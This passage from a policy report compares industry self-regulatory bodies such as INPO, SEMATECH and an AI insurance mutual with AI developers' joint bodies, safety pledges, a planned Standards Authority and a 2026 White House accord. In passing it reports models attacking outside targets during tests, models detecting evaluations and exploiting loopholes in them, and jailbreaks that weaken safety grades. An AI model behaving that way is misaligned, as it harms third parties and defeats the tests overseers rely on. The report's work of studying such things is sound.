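The Oil Spill Commission warned that both systems were designed for a repeat of the last accident. Neither could reach the deepest wells or handle a rig that had collapsed on top of its well, as happened in the Gulf in 1979. The commission also feared that funding would lapse, as it had after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989. The industry had promised large sums for research into cleaning up oil, partly through a joint body, the Marine Spill Response Corporation, but neglected the promise as memories of the spill faded.

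Preventing blowouts would require a body more like INPO. The commission recommended one in 2011 but expected it to be harder to build than INPO. Nuclear operators ran a limited number of fixed sites with a few known designs, whereas oil companies used varied and fast-changing technology that they did not want rivals to see. Oil executives also wanted protection from antitrust claims. AI developers resemble the oil companies in all these respects.

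The commission insisted that the new body be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, which sets technical standards for the industry and also lobbies for it. Industry officials had told the commission that the institute's safety standards were increasingly set at the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every company could already meet. INPO, by contrast, does not lobby or promote nuclear power. The oil industry nevertheless set up its Center for Offshore Safety within the institute in 2011.

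### Computer chips

By the mid-1980s Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in world chip sales, and US defence officials feared depending on foreign suppliers. Fourteen American companies founded SEMATECH in 1987 to improve their chip manufacturing. The federal government contributed about $100 million a year, which the members matched. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

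Members first planned to develop manufacturing methods together but were reluctant to share their best ones. They shifted most of the effort to working with their equipment suppliers, where they had a common interest and fewer secrets. Nonmembers could eventually buy the better machines too. Three members left in the early 1990s, but the rest decided they could manage without federal money, which ended in 1996.

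Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in *High-tech R&D Subsidies* (1996) that membership in SEMATECH reduced companies' total research spending by about $300 million a year. They interpret the drop as members no longer duplicating one another's work. If so, SEMATECH saved its members money, and they might have been willing to fund it themselves. The public contribution may still have mattered at the beginning, when nobody knew whether rivals could work together. In Sasaki and colleagues' model, too, outside money gets cooperation started and then becomes unnecessary.

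American companies regained the lead in chip sales in 1993. SEMATECH probably deserves only part of the credit, because Intel's processors were selling extremely well and Korean competitors were taking memory sales from Japan.

AI developers could use SEMATECH as a model for joint research on testing tools, but not for a slowdown. Its members wanted to make better chips faster, and none had to give up sales to take part.

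### Disasters and outside enforcers

Three of the five bodies began within a year of an accident. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the world's nuclear operators founded an international counterpart to INPO, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). FINRA's origins lie in a financial disaster. An accident shows companies that they share a reputation, and it makes the threat of harsh regulation believable. These effects occur together, so these cases cannot show which one moves companies to act.

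SEMATECH is an exception, since its founders were responding to foreign competition. Nuclear insurance is a more useful exception. Utilities would not build reactors without affordable cover, so Congress passed a law in 1957 that required them to carry insurance and limited their liability. Insurers responded by forming a joint pool, more than 20 years before Three Mile Island. The legal requirement had created a joint institution without an accident to prompt it, although the pool's cover and inspections did not prevent the one at Three Mile Island.

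A disaster does not guarantee a lasting institution, either. The oil industry had a major spill in 1989 and still had no way of sealing a deepwater well in 2010. Companies are most willing to pay in the first months after a disaster, so a body that depends on voluntary contributions may lose its income just as public attention fades. INPO avoided this by making its dues a condition of something utilities need every year.

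The stronger bodies also had outside support. An insurer and a regulator back INPO, the SEC backs FINRA, and permit rules support the well containment company. Responsible Care had neither an insurer nor a regulator behind it in the years when its members lagged behind. American power companies had avoided federal rules on toxic coal ash by adopting their own voluntary plan, but in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

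A regulator's backing does not by itself make an industry body's standards strict. The US Interior Department adopted many of the American Petroleum Institute's standards as federal rules, which gave them legal force but did not make them stricter. The department had come to depend on the industry's experts and had no independent standard to compare theirs with. The nuclear regulator, by contrast, runs its own inspections and can close a plant regardless of INPO's assessment.

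That independence may be shrinking. Camacho reported that Nieh has defended plans for fewer federal inspections partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If the government relies on INPO while new companies stay out of it, some reactors could get less supervision from both.

### A mutual insurer for AI developers

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI developers could build something like the nuclear system before they have a disaster of their own, by jointly owning an insurer that covers them against catastrophic accidents. Because each member would help pay for the others' accidents, all would have a reason to demand inspections, fund safety research and charge careless members more. Members would also elect the insurer's board, which would give them some say over one another's conduct.

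The article does not expect this to happen without government action. Insurers dislike new risks with no history of losses. Those it consulted might offer cover of a few hundred million dollars at 6–10% of the limit per year, or $18–30 million for a $300 million policy. Much above $500 million, they would probably offer nothing. It therefore proposes a law with the following conditions:

- Only the few companies at the frontier would have to buy the insurance.
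- It would cover named catastrophes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons, and insurers could not exclude them.
- Each policy would cover about $2 billion or more.
- The insurer would need a high financial rating, and a company could not use a captive, an insurer that it owns by itself.
- If developers failed to form a mutual, the government would make existing insurers cover them jointly, at higher prices.

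A broad insurance requirement with low coverage limits would do much less. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own, and ordinary insurers would compete for small policies without studying the worst risks. The proposal also depends on clear rules about who pays for harm. If courts hold a company liable only when it falls below the industry's usual standard, a single insurer could save money by keeping that standard low.

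The history of the nuclear industry supports the emphasis on paying in advance. Since 1975, American law has required every nuclear operator to contribute if damage from an accident at any plant exceeds the ordinary insurance, but operators pay only after the accident. They formed a mutual insurer and an effective inspection body only after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying premiums upfront. As in the models of pool punishment, money committed beforehand seems to give members more reason to watch one another, though the accident itself explains the change equally well.

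The comparison is also weaker because the nuclear mutual covers damage to its members' own plants and their lost power, while an AI mutual would mainly cover harm to other people. In the nuclear industry, an older pool of outside insurers covers harm to the public. Utilities want to protect their expensive reactors even if nobody sues, but AI developers would care about a stranger's losses only as far as the law made them pay.

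The mutual would also have very few members to share a loss. If five developers each paid $100 million a year, the mutual would need four years to collect enough for one $2 billion claim. Their models may have the same weaknesses, so several claims could arrive together. The mutual would need help from larger insurers or the government, and a government guarantee would reduce the members' incentive to be careful.

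Insurers would also find it difficult to set prices. They have a reasonable record with rare dangers they know about. In 1981 their premiums implied one serious reactor accident in about 400 years of operation, while the latest government study had estimated one in 20,000, and a later review found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. But they failed to anticipate the terrorist attacks of September 2001 or the business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic. Most of the relevant AI experts work for the companies that would buy the cover. An insurer could still require specific precautions and charge more for larger operations, even if it could not tell which developers were more careful.

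Cristian Trout, who wrote the article, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from more interest in AI insurance but did not fund the research. The article's most convincing point is that a legal requirement can lead companies to cooperate without a disaster, as it did for nuclear insurers in 1957. Utilities accepted that law because they could not build nuclear plants without it. AI developers have much less reason to welcome such a law because they are already building their systems without one.

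### The limits of comparing cases

These five bodies all lasted long enough for someone to write about them. Companies that discussed a joint body and gave up left no budgets or inspection reports, and perhaps no public trace. The surviving records therefore don't show whether many industries tried to organise before an accident and failed, or whether few tried. In the first case, the link between disasters and success would be real, while in the second it would show only that companies seldom think about joint safety until something goes wrong.

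The best-supported bodies are also the hardest to evaluate. INPO and FINRA cover nearly all of their industries, so researchers have no comparison group. King and Lenox had one for Responsible Care because many chemical companies stayed out, which is a sign of a weaker scheme. The contrast between INPO's success and Responsible Care's disappointing results therefore rests on different kinds of evidence: a before-and-after study of INPO and a comparison of Responsible Care's members with nonmembers.

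A safety body's strong outside backing may be partly a result of its success. Insurers began to rely on INPO's grades because the grades were informative, and a regulator is more likely to cooperate with a body that its own inspectors respect. Giving a new AI body the same legal support would not necessarily make its judgements as good.

AI also changes much faster than reactors. INPO inspects a plant every two years, and the reactor changes little between visits. A developer may replace its best model several times in that period, so a grade for one model would be of little use in judging the next. INPO's inspectors refined their methods over decades on a small number of designs, yet they are struggling to persuade start-ups that those methods suit a new kind of reactor. An AI body could inspect a company's practices, such as how it tests models and responds to warnings, since these last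 longer than any one model. It would still have to earn its authority more quickly than INPO, which needed almost nine years and a regulator's help to remove the managers of one badly run plant.

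## Joint bodies and shared standards AI developers have already built

AI developers began founding joint bodies in 2016, without waiting for an accident like the one that led to INPO. They have since set up several more and signed a series of pledges. However, none of the bodies in the table can order a member to fix a problem or withdraw a model.

| Body | Founded | Members | Yearly revenue | Power over members |
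|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | 2016 | 128 companies, universities and non-profits in 2024 | $9.0 million in 2024 | Its board approves applications to join |
| MLCommons | Began with benchmarks in 2018 | More than 125 in 2024 | $7.8 million in 2024 | Publishes safety grades for AI models |
| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Six frontier developers | $2 million in fiscal 2024, $3 million in fiscal 2025 | Sets entry criteria and limits the use of shared information |
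| Open Secure AI Alliance | July 2026 | More than 120 by August 2026 | Members donate software | None so far |

### Advice and research

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI to make sure that AI benefits society, according to the Partnership's *Progress Through Partnership*. By 2024 its partners came from 16 countries (Partnership on AI, 2025). Under the rules in its *Transparency and Governance*, companies and non-profits hold equal numbers of board seats, and directors cannot decide what a project concludes. These rules limit the companies' control over the Partnership without giving it authority over them.

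The Partnership's finances illustrate upfront investment. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* show that it took in $17.7 million in 2017 and 2018 and spent only $3.8 million. It then ran a deficit every year for the next five years, and its net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6 million. Donors gave $5.8 million in 2022, a little over half their 2018 total, before contributions recovered to $8.4 million in 2024. Part of the decline may be an accounting effect, since the founders made multi-year grants, which non-profits often record when donors promise them. Either way, the early money sustained the Partnership while its income did not cover its costs.

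The Partnership has used this money mainly to write guidance and bring people together. In 2020 it launched a public database of AI incidents, which now holds more than 1,000 reports, and in 2023 it published guidance on releasing general-purpose models. In 2024, 16 organisations, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, described how they were applying its framework for AI-generated media. Conversations among its members also inspired a separate coalition that develops technical labels showing where a picture or video came from.

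It is much less clear whether the Partnership on AI has changed how companies behave. The digital-rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes. In 2026, ten years after its founding, the Partnership announced an annual report on whether the industry's actions produce results. The report will draw on a public tracker where organisations submit accounts of their own progress, so its value will depend on how closely anyone checks those accounts.

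The Frontier Model Forum is smaller and more specialised. To join, a company must show that it can develop or widely deploy frontier models, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model fairly generously. A model qualifies if it outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least 12 months, so a company somewhat behind the leaders could still join.

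Each member has one seat on the Forum's board, and most of the six directors work in policy or public affairs. INPO, by contrast, presents its grades to chief executives, who can replace a plant's managers. The Forum's directors are well placed to agree on a document, but they probably have less influence over when their companies release a model.

The Forum mostly produces such documents. Its briefs and technical reports cover how to test for dangerous capabilities, protect models from theft and use outside assessors. A brief from May 2025 describes an emerging industry consensus on when a model's knowledge of biology calls for further tests or stronger safeguards. Another sorts biological test results into those that companies should publish, share only with trusted experts or keep private. Companies can adopt this advice without waiting for rivals, but they can also ignore it.

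The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that began in late 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported it with three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn. In its annual report, the Forum gives only the total, so the companies' share is unclear. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. The non-profit that originally managed the fund announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over.

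One of these grants paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took it. The result gave developers a reason to strengthen safeguards, and any safety team or regulator can use the questions. A small amount of shared money can therefore produce something valuable, at least when it funds research that doesn't threaten any member's lead.

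### Sharing flaws and incidents

The Frontier Model Forum's member companies took a few months to set up the research fund but 20 months to agree on sharing information. This fits the earlier conclusion that companies share money more readily than secrets. Since the agreement took effect, the Forum has begun to turn what members share into common tools, including test data and advice on answering questions that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It plans to keep some of these tools private because attackers could use them too.

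Outsiders cannot judge how well the agreement works. The Forum's February 2026 update contains no count of warnings, no measure of how quickly members acted on them and no example of an attack they prevented. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but the Forum could publish totals without revealing any flaw. INPO also keeps its grades private, but researchers could at least count unplanned reactor shutdowns.

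The Open Secure AI Alliance formed on July 27, 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It started with about two dozen members and had more than 120 a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Members include banks, chipmakers and security firms. They also contribute software, such as Microsoft's toolkit for finding risks in AI systems.

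On August 4 the Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a set of guidelines for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents. Organisations would confidentially report incidents, near misses and misbehaviour by agents. The Alliance would analyse each report, notify anyone affected, look for failures that recur across its membership and recommend fixes. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, and the Linux Foundation published the proposal for public comment.

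This response was impressively fast, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the new Alliance by early August. Anthropic had disclosed on July 31 that three of its models attacked outside targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. The Alliance therefore included many potential victims, including Hugging Face, but neither of the companies whose tests had caused the known accidents. Those companies have the most useful information to report, and because the scheme is voluntary, they can withhold it.

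### Testing one another's models

MLCommons grew out of tests that compare how fast different computers run AI software (AIwire, 2024). In December 2024 it launched AILuminate, a safety benchmark that tests a model with more than 24,000 prompts from twelve hazard categories (insideHPC, *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark*, 2024). Other AI models judge the answers, and MLCommons publishes grades overall and for each hazard. Customers can compare these grades, so a company has a commercial reason to do well even if it has made no commitments.

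Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" grades in ordinary use, but every model became less safe when testers tried to jailbreak it. MLCommons ran these tests on 39 models. A company that reported only its ordinary-use results would therefore give customers too favourable a picture. But a benchmark built from prompts is little help in judging an agent that works for hours with access to other computers, as in the accidents of July 2026.

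The work has also gone more slowly than planned. MLCommons expected to release French, Chinese and Hindi versions in early 2025, but it still listed the Chinese and Hindi versions as in development after publishing a draft jailbreak benchmark.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its usual external safeguards so that the other could examine the models themselves. They published the results that August.

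Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help with simulated misuse, such as requests about drugs and weapons. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes. Both companies cautioned against exact comparisons, partly because each knew its own models better.

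The exercise needed no new organisation, and because the companies tested only models that were already on sale, neither had to delay a release or reveal what it was building next. But their cooperation was fragile. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, although it said it would keep access open for safety tests. Two companies can probably repeat such an exercise whenever both expect to benefit, but it would take a permanent body to make them continue when one expects to look bad.

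Even a permanent body might miss dangerous behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to detect when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a good result is less reassuring than it used to be.

### Pledges and formal standards

Companies can also adopt shared standards without joining an organization. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included China's Zhipu AI, so the pledge reached beyond the Frontier Model Forum's American membership. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no precaution could keep the risk below that level. However, each company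 sets its own threshold and faces no penalty for crossing it.

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one before the Seoul summit, so the pledge made there to write one changed little for them. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, just in time for the deadline, which suggests that the pledge influenced companies that had not yet written one.

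The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more force because a law backs it. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies and other groups. Developers of the most powerful models agree to write a safety framework, assess severe risks, allow outside evaluation in many cases, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They also agree not to release a model until they judge its risks acceptable.

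Signing is voluntary, but the obligations in the EU's AI Act apply to everyone who sells such models in Europe. Signing gives a company a clearer way to show that it complies, and companies that don't sign must show it another way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Five of the Forum's six members signed the code in 2025. Meta, the sixth, refused, citing legal uncertainty. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

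International standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), work more slowly and cover more ordinary risks. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have issued standards that define AI terms, guide risk management and describe ways to measure bias. Companies can pay an auditor to certify that they follow ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Anthropic obtained this certificate in early 2025.

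For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and found that few companies adopt these standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 an exception. In line with the theory of collective action, they suggest that companies readily follow standards that make their products work together, because each company benefits from compatibility. Railways, for example, adopt a common track width. Standards that protect outsiders from harm usually need support from regulators, customers or public opinion. In some industries a dominant customer can demand certificates from all its suppliers, but so many kinds of business buy AI models that no customer has comparable power.

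Overlap makes adoption even less likely. The Frontier Model Forum, MLCommons and government institutes publish guidance that serves much the same purpose as a formal standard, so a company can choose whichever suits it. Roberts and Ziosi recommend that ISO handle well-understood problems while newer, faster bodies write detailed specifications for frontier AI. Their work is already connected to some extent, since MLCommons bases its definition of a jailbreak on a planned update to an ISO standard.

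The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are much vaguer and contain no test that a company could fail. They came out of a meeting King Charles held with AI leaders in Scotland that September. The ten principles describe AI as an engine of human progress and call for caution at the frontier, human accountability where the stakes are highest, and a fair division of benefits and burdens, as Constantin reported in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

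It is uncertain what the companies have agreed to. LaCasse calls them signatories but says it is unclear whether the principles bind them. The Ditchley Foundation, which drafted the text, describes the companies' staff only as contributors in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), and says the aim is not to prescribe a system of regulation. LaCasse also describes a more specific pledge that developers made to the White House in September 2026. They agreed to set up internal safety teams and arrange outside evaluations by December 31, and to create internal controls and independent compliance committees by January 31, 2027. Anyone can check whether they meet these deadlines, but there is no known penalty for missing them.

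### What members pay and what they avoid

Joint bodies cost AI companies very little compared with AI itself. The Partnership on AI, MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum had combined revenue of less than $19 million in 2024 (the MLCommons figure is from ProPublica's *Mlcommons Association*). That is less than a fifth of INPO's 2010 budget. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft reported about $230 billion of capital spending for 2024 (Microsoft's fiscal year ended in June). On average, these four companies spent as much as the three bodies' annual revenue every 43 minutes, and as much as the Forum's in under five.

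The comparison is rough. Capital spending includes Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but it excludes researchers' salaries and everything that OpenAI and Anthropic spend. The joint bodies' revenue excludes the time that members' employees give them, and MLCommons spends part of its money on speed tests. Correcting for all this could change the ratio by a factor of several, but the bodies' revenue would still be small compared with the companies' spending. The Forum's revenue rose by half in the following year, while the four companies' capital spending rose by about two-thirds.

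A small budget would matter less if members were giving up other things. The next table gives a rough judgement of what each arrangement requires members to give up, using most of the categories described at the beginning.

| Arrangement | Money | Experts' time | Secrets | Later releases | Freedom to act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Yearly contribution | Some | None | None | None |
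| Frontier Model Forum | Fees and research grants | Yes | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | None | None |
| MLCommons' safety benchmark | Some | Some | None | None | None |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests | Little | Yes | Weaknesses in released models | None | None |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Donated software | Some | Incidents, if members adopt SAFE | None | None |
| Seoul commitments | Little | Yes | An outline of safety plans | Above the company's own threshold | A promise to stop at that threshold |
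| EU code of practice | Cost of compliance | Yes | Reports to the regulator | Until the company judges the risk acceptable | Limits backed by law |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Audit fees | Yes | Records shown to an auditor | None | Little |
| Dumfries House Principles | None | Little | None | None | None |

None of the arrangements imposes a fixed delay on new models, which would probably be the heaviest burden on companies. Only the Seoul commitments and the EU code could stop a release, and both let the company decide when its model is too dangerous. The joint bodies mostly ask for money and experts, and the Forum's agreement is the main example of companies giving up valuable secrets.

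After long negotiations, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) still wants clearer legal protection for companies that share information. The EU code, by contrast, reduces legal uncertainty for its signatories, which helps explain why companies accepted its heavier demands.

### Whether companies keep their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the most systematic study of compliance, scored 16 companies on eight commitments made in 2023. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 companies scored zero.

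These scores measure what companies disclose, which does not always match what they do. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it would score zero, and it has some reason to keep its defences secret from thieves. The study therefore shows that the public could not verify many of the promises, but it does not show that companies broke them. This distinction matters less for a coordination institution, because rivals have little reason to be reassured by compliance they cannot see.

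Two cases show how far companies can stretch a vague commitment. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said it would finish it within three months, but took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a first safety document for the model. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them, and no body had the authority to decide who was right.

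There is even less evidence that the promises reduce harm. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on how well voluntary measures work. In a foreword to their report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, describes the world's methods of managing AI risk as "still immature". Many companies adopted safety frameworks around the time they improved their models' safeguards for other reasons, so a good safety record would be hard to attribute to the frameworks. Serious accidents are also too rare to allow a useful comparison between companies that signed a pledge and those that did not.

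### Cheap substitutes or groundwork

A sceptic could conclude that these bodies exist mainly to make binding rules seem unnecessary. They are inexpensive, they don't affect when companies release models, and companies can cite them when legislators ask what the industry is doing. AI companies could use them to avoid regulation, as American power companies did with coal ash, and achieve as little as Responsible Care did on pollution. On this view, each new pledge harms the public by easing pressure that might have led to a law.

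The Frontier Model Forum does not lobby, so it is a less obvious tool for this purpose than the American Petroleum Institute. Its members can still lobby separately and cite their work in the Forum when they do.

The history of safety frameworks supports a more hopeful view. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, other companies copied the idea, and the Seoul commitments made it a shared promise. The Forum then wrote detailed advice on what a framework should contain. In 2025 the EU code and a California law made publishing or following a framework something regulators could enforce. Lawmakers could build on an existing practice, and companies that already followed it could hardly argue that it was impossible. Bengio and colleagues also note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary practices into legal requirements.

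The Forum developed similarly on a smaller scale. Its members started with money and documents, and within two years they trusted one another enough to exchange jailbreaks. This experience may also have helped three of the companies plan a standards authority in 2026.

But the parts that became law were the least burdensome for companies. Companies must now write down their thresholds, but each still chooses its own. Nothing in the record shows companies moving from shared documents to a shared limit on development, which would require them to give up releases and the freedom to act alone. The process also took almost three years, from Anthropic's first framework to the date when the European Commission could start issuing fines. That is about twice as long as the 18-month dangerous period in Gan's model of the race.

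The two interpretations are compatible, because the same body can save legislators work and give companies an argument for delay. Which effect is larger depends mostly on what governments do. The EU had already decided to regulate, and the companies' earlier work supplied much of the content of its rules. If no law is coming, the same documents could remain the only restraint, and companies would be free to revise them whenever a rival got ahead.

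## The 2026 plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a joint body with a wider remit than any they had built before. Its founders wanted the US government to oversee it, but when that plan stalled they decided to go ahead alone. As of early December 2026 no launch has been reported, so the case is mainly evidence of how rivals begin to organise.

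### A standards body or a government regulator

The plan began with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay that Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. Hassabis argues that companies and countries are racing so hard that AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. He proposes that the United States set up a standards body like FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that American brokers must join.

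The body would choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever country it came from. Less capable models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. At first, developers would voluntarily submit each frontier model for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or bypass its safeguards. Companies would help write the first tests. Later, the body would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could tune a model to pass them.

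The authority might later gain two stronger powers. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the authority could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers.

Hassabis wants substantial funding, mostly from industry, because the body would need world-class experts and enough computing power for large-scale tests. The essay gives no figure. If three founders split a budget the size of INPO's in 2010, each would pay $33 million a year; with a budget the size of FINRA's, each would pay over $330 million. Even the smaller share is eleven times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in fiscal 2025. The companies would also have to share control of the body with independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, who would sit on its board.

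The 30-day review could hurt a participating company most while it is voluntary. If four developers finished equally good models on the same day and three submitted theirs for a month of tests, the fourth would have the market to itself for that month. In Gan's model of the race, a month's delay that lowered cumulative hazard by 0.01 would be worthwhile for three companies acting together but not for one acting alone. The comparison is loose because Gan models slower research rather than later releases. The real delay might also be shorter than a month, because a company can run its own final checks during the review.

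A month before Hassabis's essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a government regulator in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The regulator would be patterned on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only on those four grounds and with safeguards against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected.

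Amodei's essay also explains why Anthropic had not asked for this earlier. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought that detailed rules might miss the real dangers, so it supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. It changed its position after its Claude Mythos Preview model showed how much frontier models could do in cyberattacks. Anthropic had, in effect, waited for better information before settling on a design. The drawback of waiting is delay, and Amodei now worries that the government's first steps are at least a year behind the technology.

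| | Hassabis's standards body | Amodei's regulator | The authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A self-regulatory body under federal oversight | The government, perhaps with authorised private testers | The companies |
| Which models it covers | Those above a threshold on regularly updated benchmarks | Those trained with more than a set amount of computing power | Undecided, but the authority would set the threshold |
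| Review before release | Voluntary at first, then compulsory | Compulsory | Support for tests by third parties |
| Power to stop a release | Later, by closing the US market to models that fail | Yes, for four kinds of risk | None reported |
| What companies give up first | Money, experts' time and early access to their models | Freedom to release a model that fails | Probably money and experts' time |

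On paper, Amodei's plan would require companies to give up more at the start, but they would give up nothing until Congress passed a law, and Amodei expects that Congress can take several years to act. Hassabis's plan could begin much sooner, but during its voluntary phase, a company that submitted its models would have no assurance that its rivals would do the same. A law that bound every developer on the same day would spare careful companies that risk.

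### How the government dropped out

The Trump administration had already taken a small step towards testing models before release. On June 2, 2026, the president signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before they go on sale, if their developers agree. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed a signing ceremony because a similar policy might weaken America's technological lead (Fortune, 2026). *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, suggested that developers consider allowing for the extra month in their release schedules.

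Officials finished the detailed framework that summer. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House then decided not to publish the framework, so that only a select group of companies would know the details. Some secrecy about the tests makes sense, since a developer could otherwise tune a model to pass them, but customers, auditors and smaller developers cannot use a standard they are not allowed to read.

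The three companies wanted a permanent body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the order stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese-language summary of an article in the American technology news outlet The Information, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Stan, summarising the same article, reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. The two accounts fit together if the executives' objections swayed officials. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) says Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a standards body.

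Both executives had questioned new AI regulation in general, but their companies also had commercial reasons to object. Meta competes with the three founders and might have had to pass tests that they helped write. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so a body that could coordinate a slowdown could have reduced its sales.

The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more, 李 reports. The companies were already in talks, which had begun before Amodei publicly called in September for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15 and traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an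 AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies meant to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

By then a working group was discussing who should lead the authority. 李 lists several candidates, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's own AI testing centre. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. The mix of people from both parties suggests the founders wanted the authority to survive a change of government. Christiano also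 sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which shows how hard it is to find experts with no ties to the companies.

### The accord and the task force

On September 29, five days after the plan became public, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company agreed to four layers of control: it would monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check the controls, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this work.

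Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duty, but it mentions that laws might eventually follow. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, treated it as evidence that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

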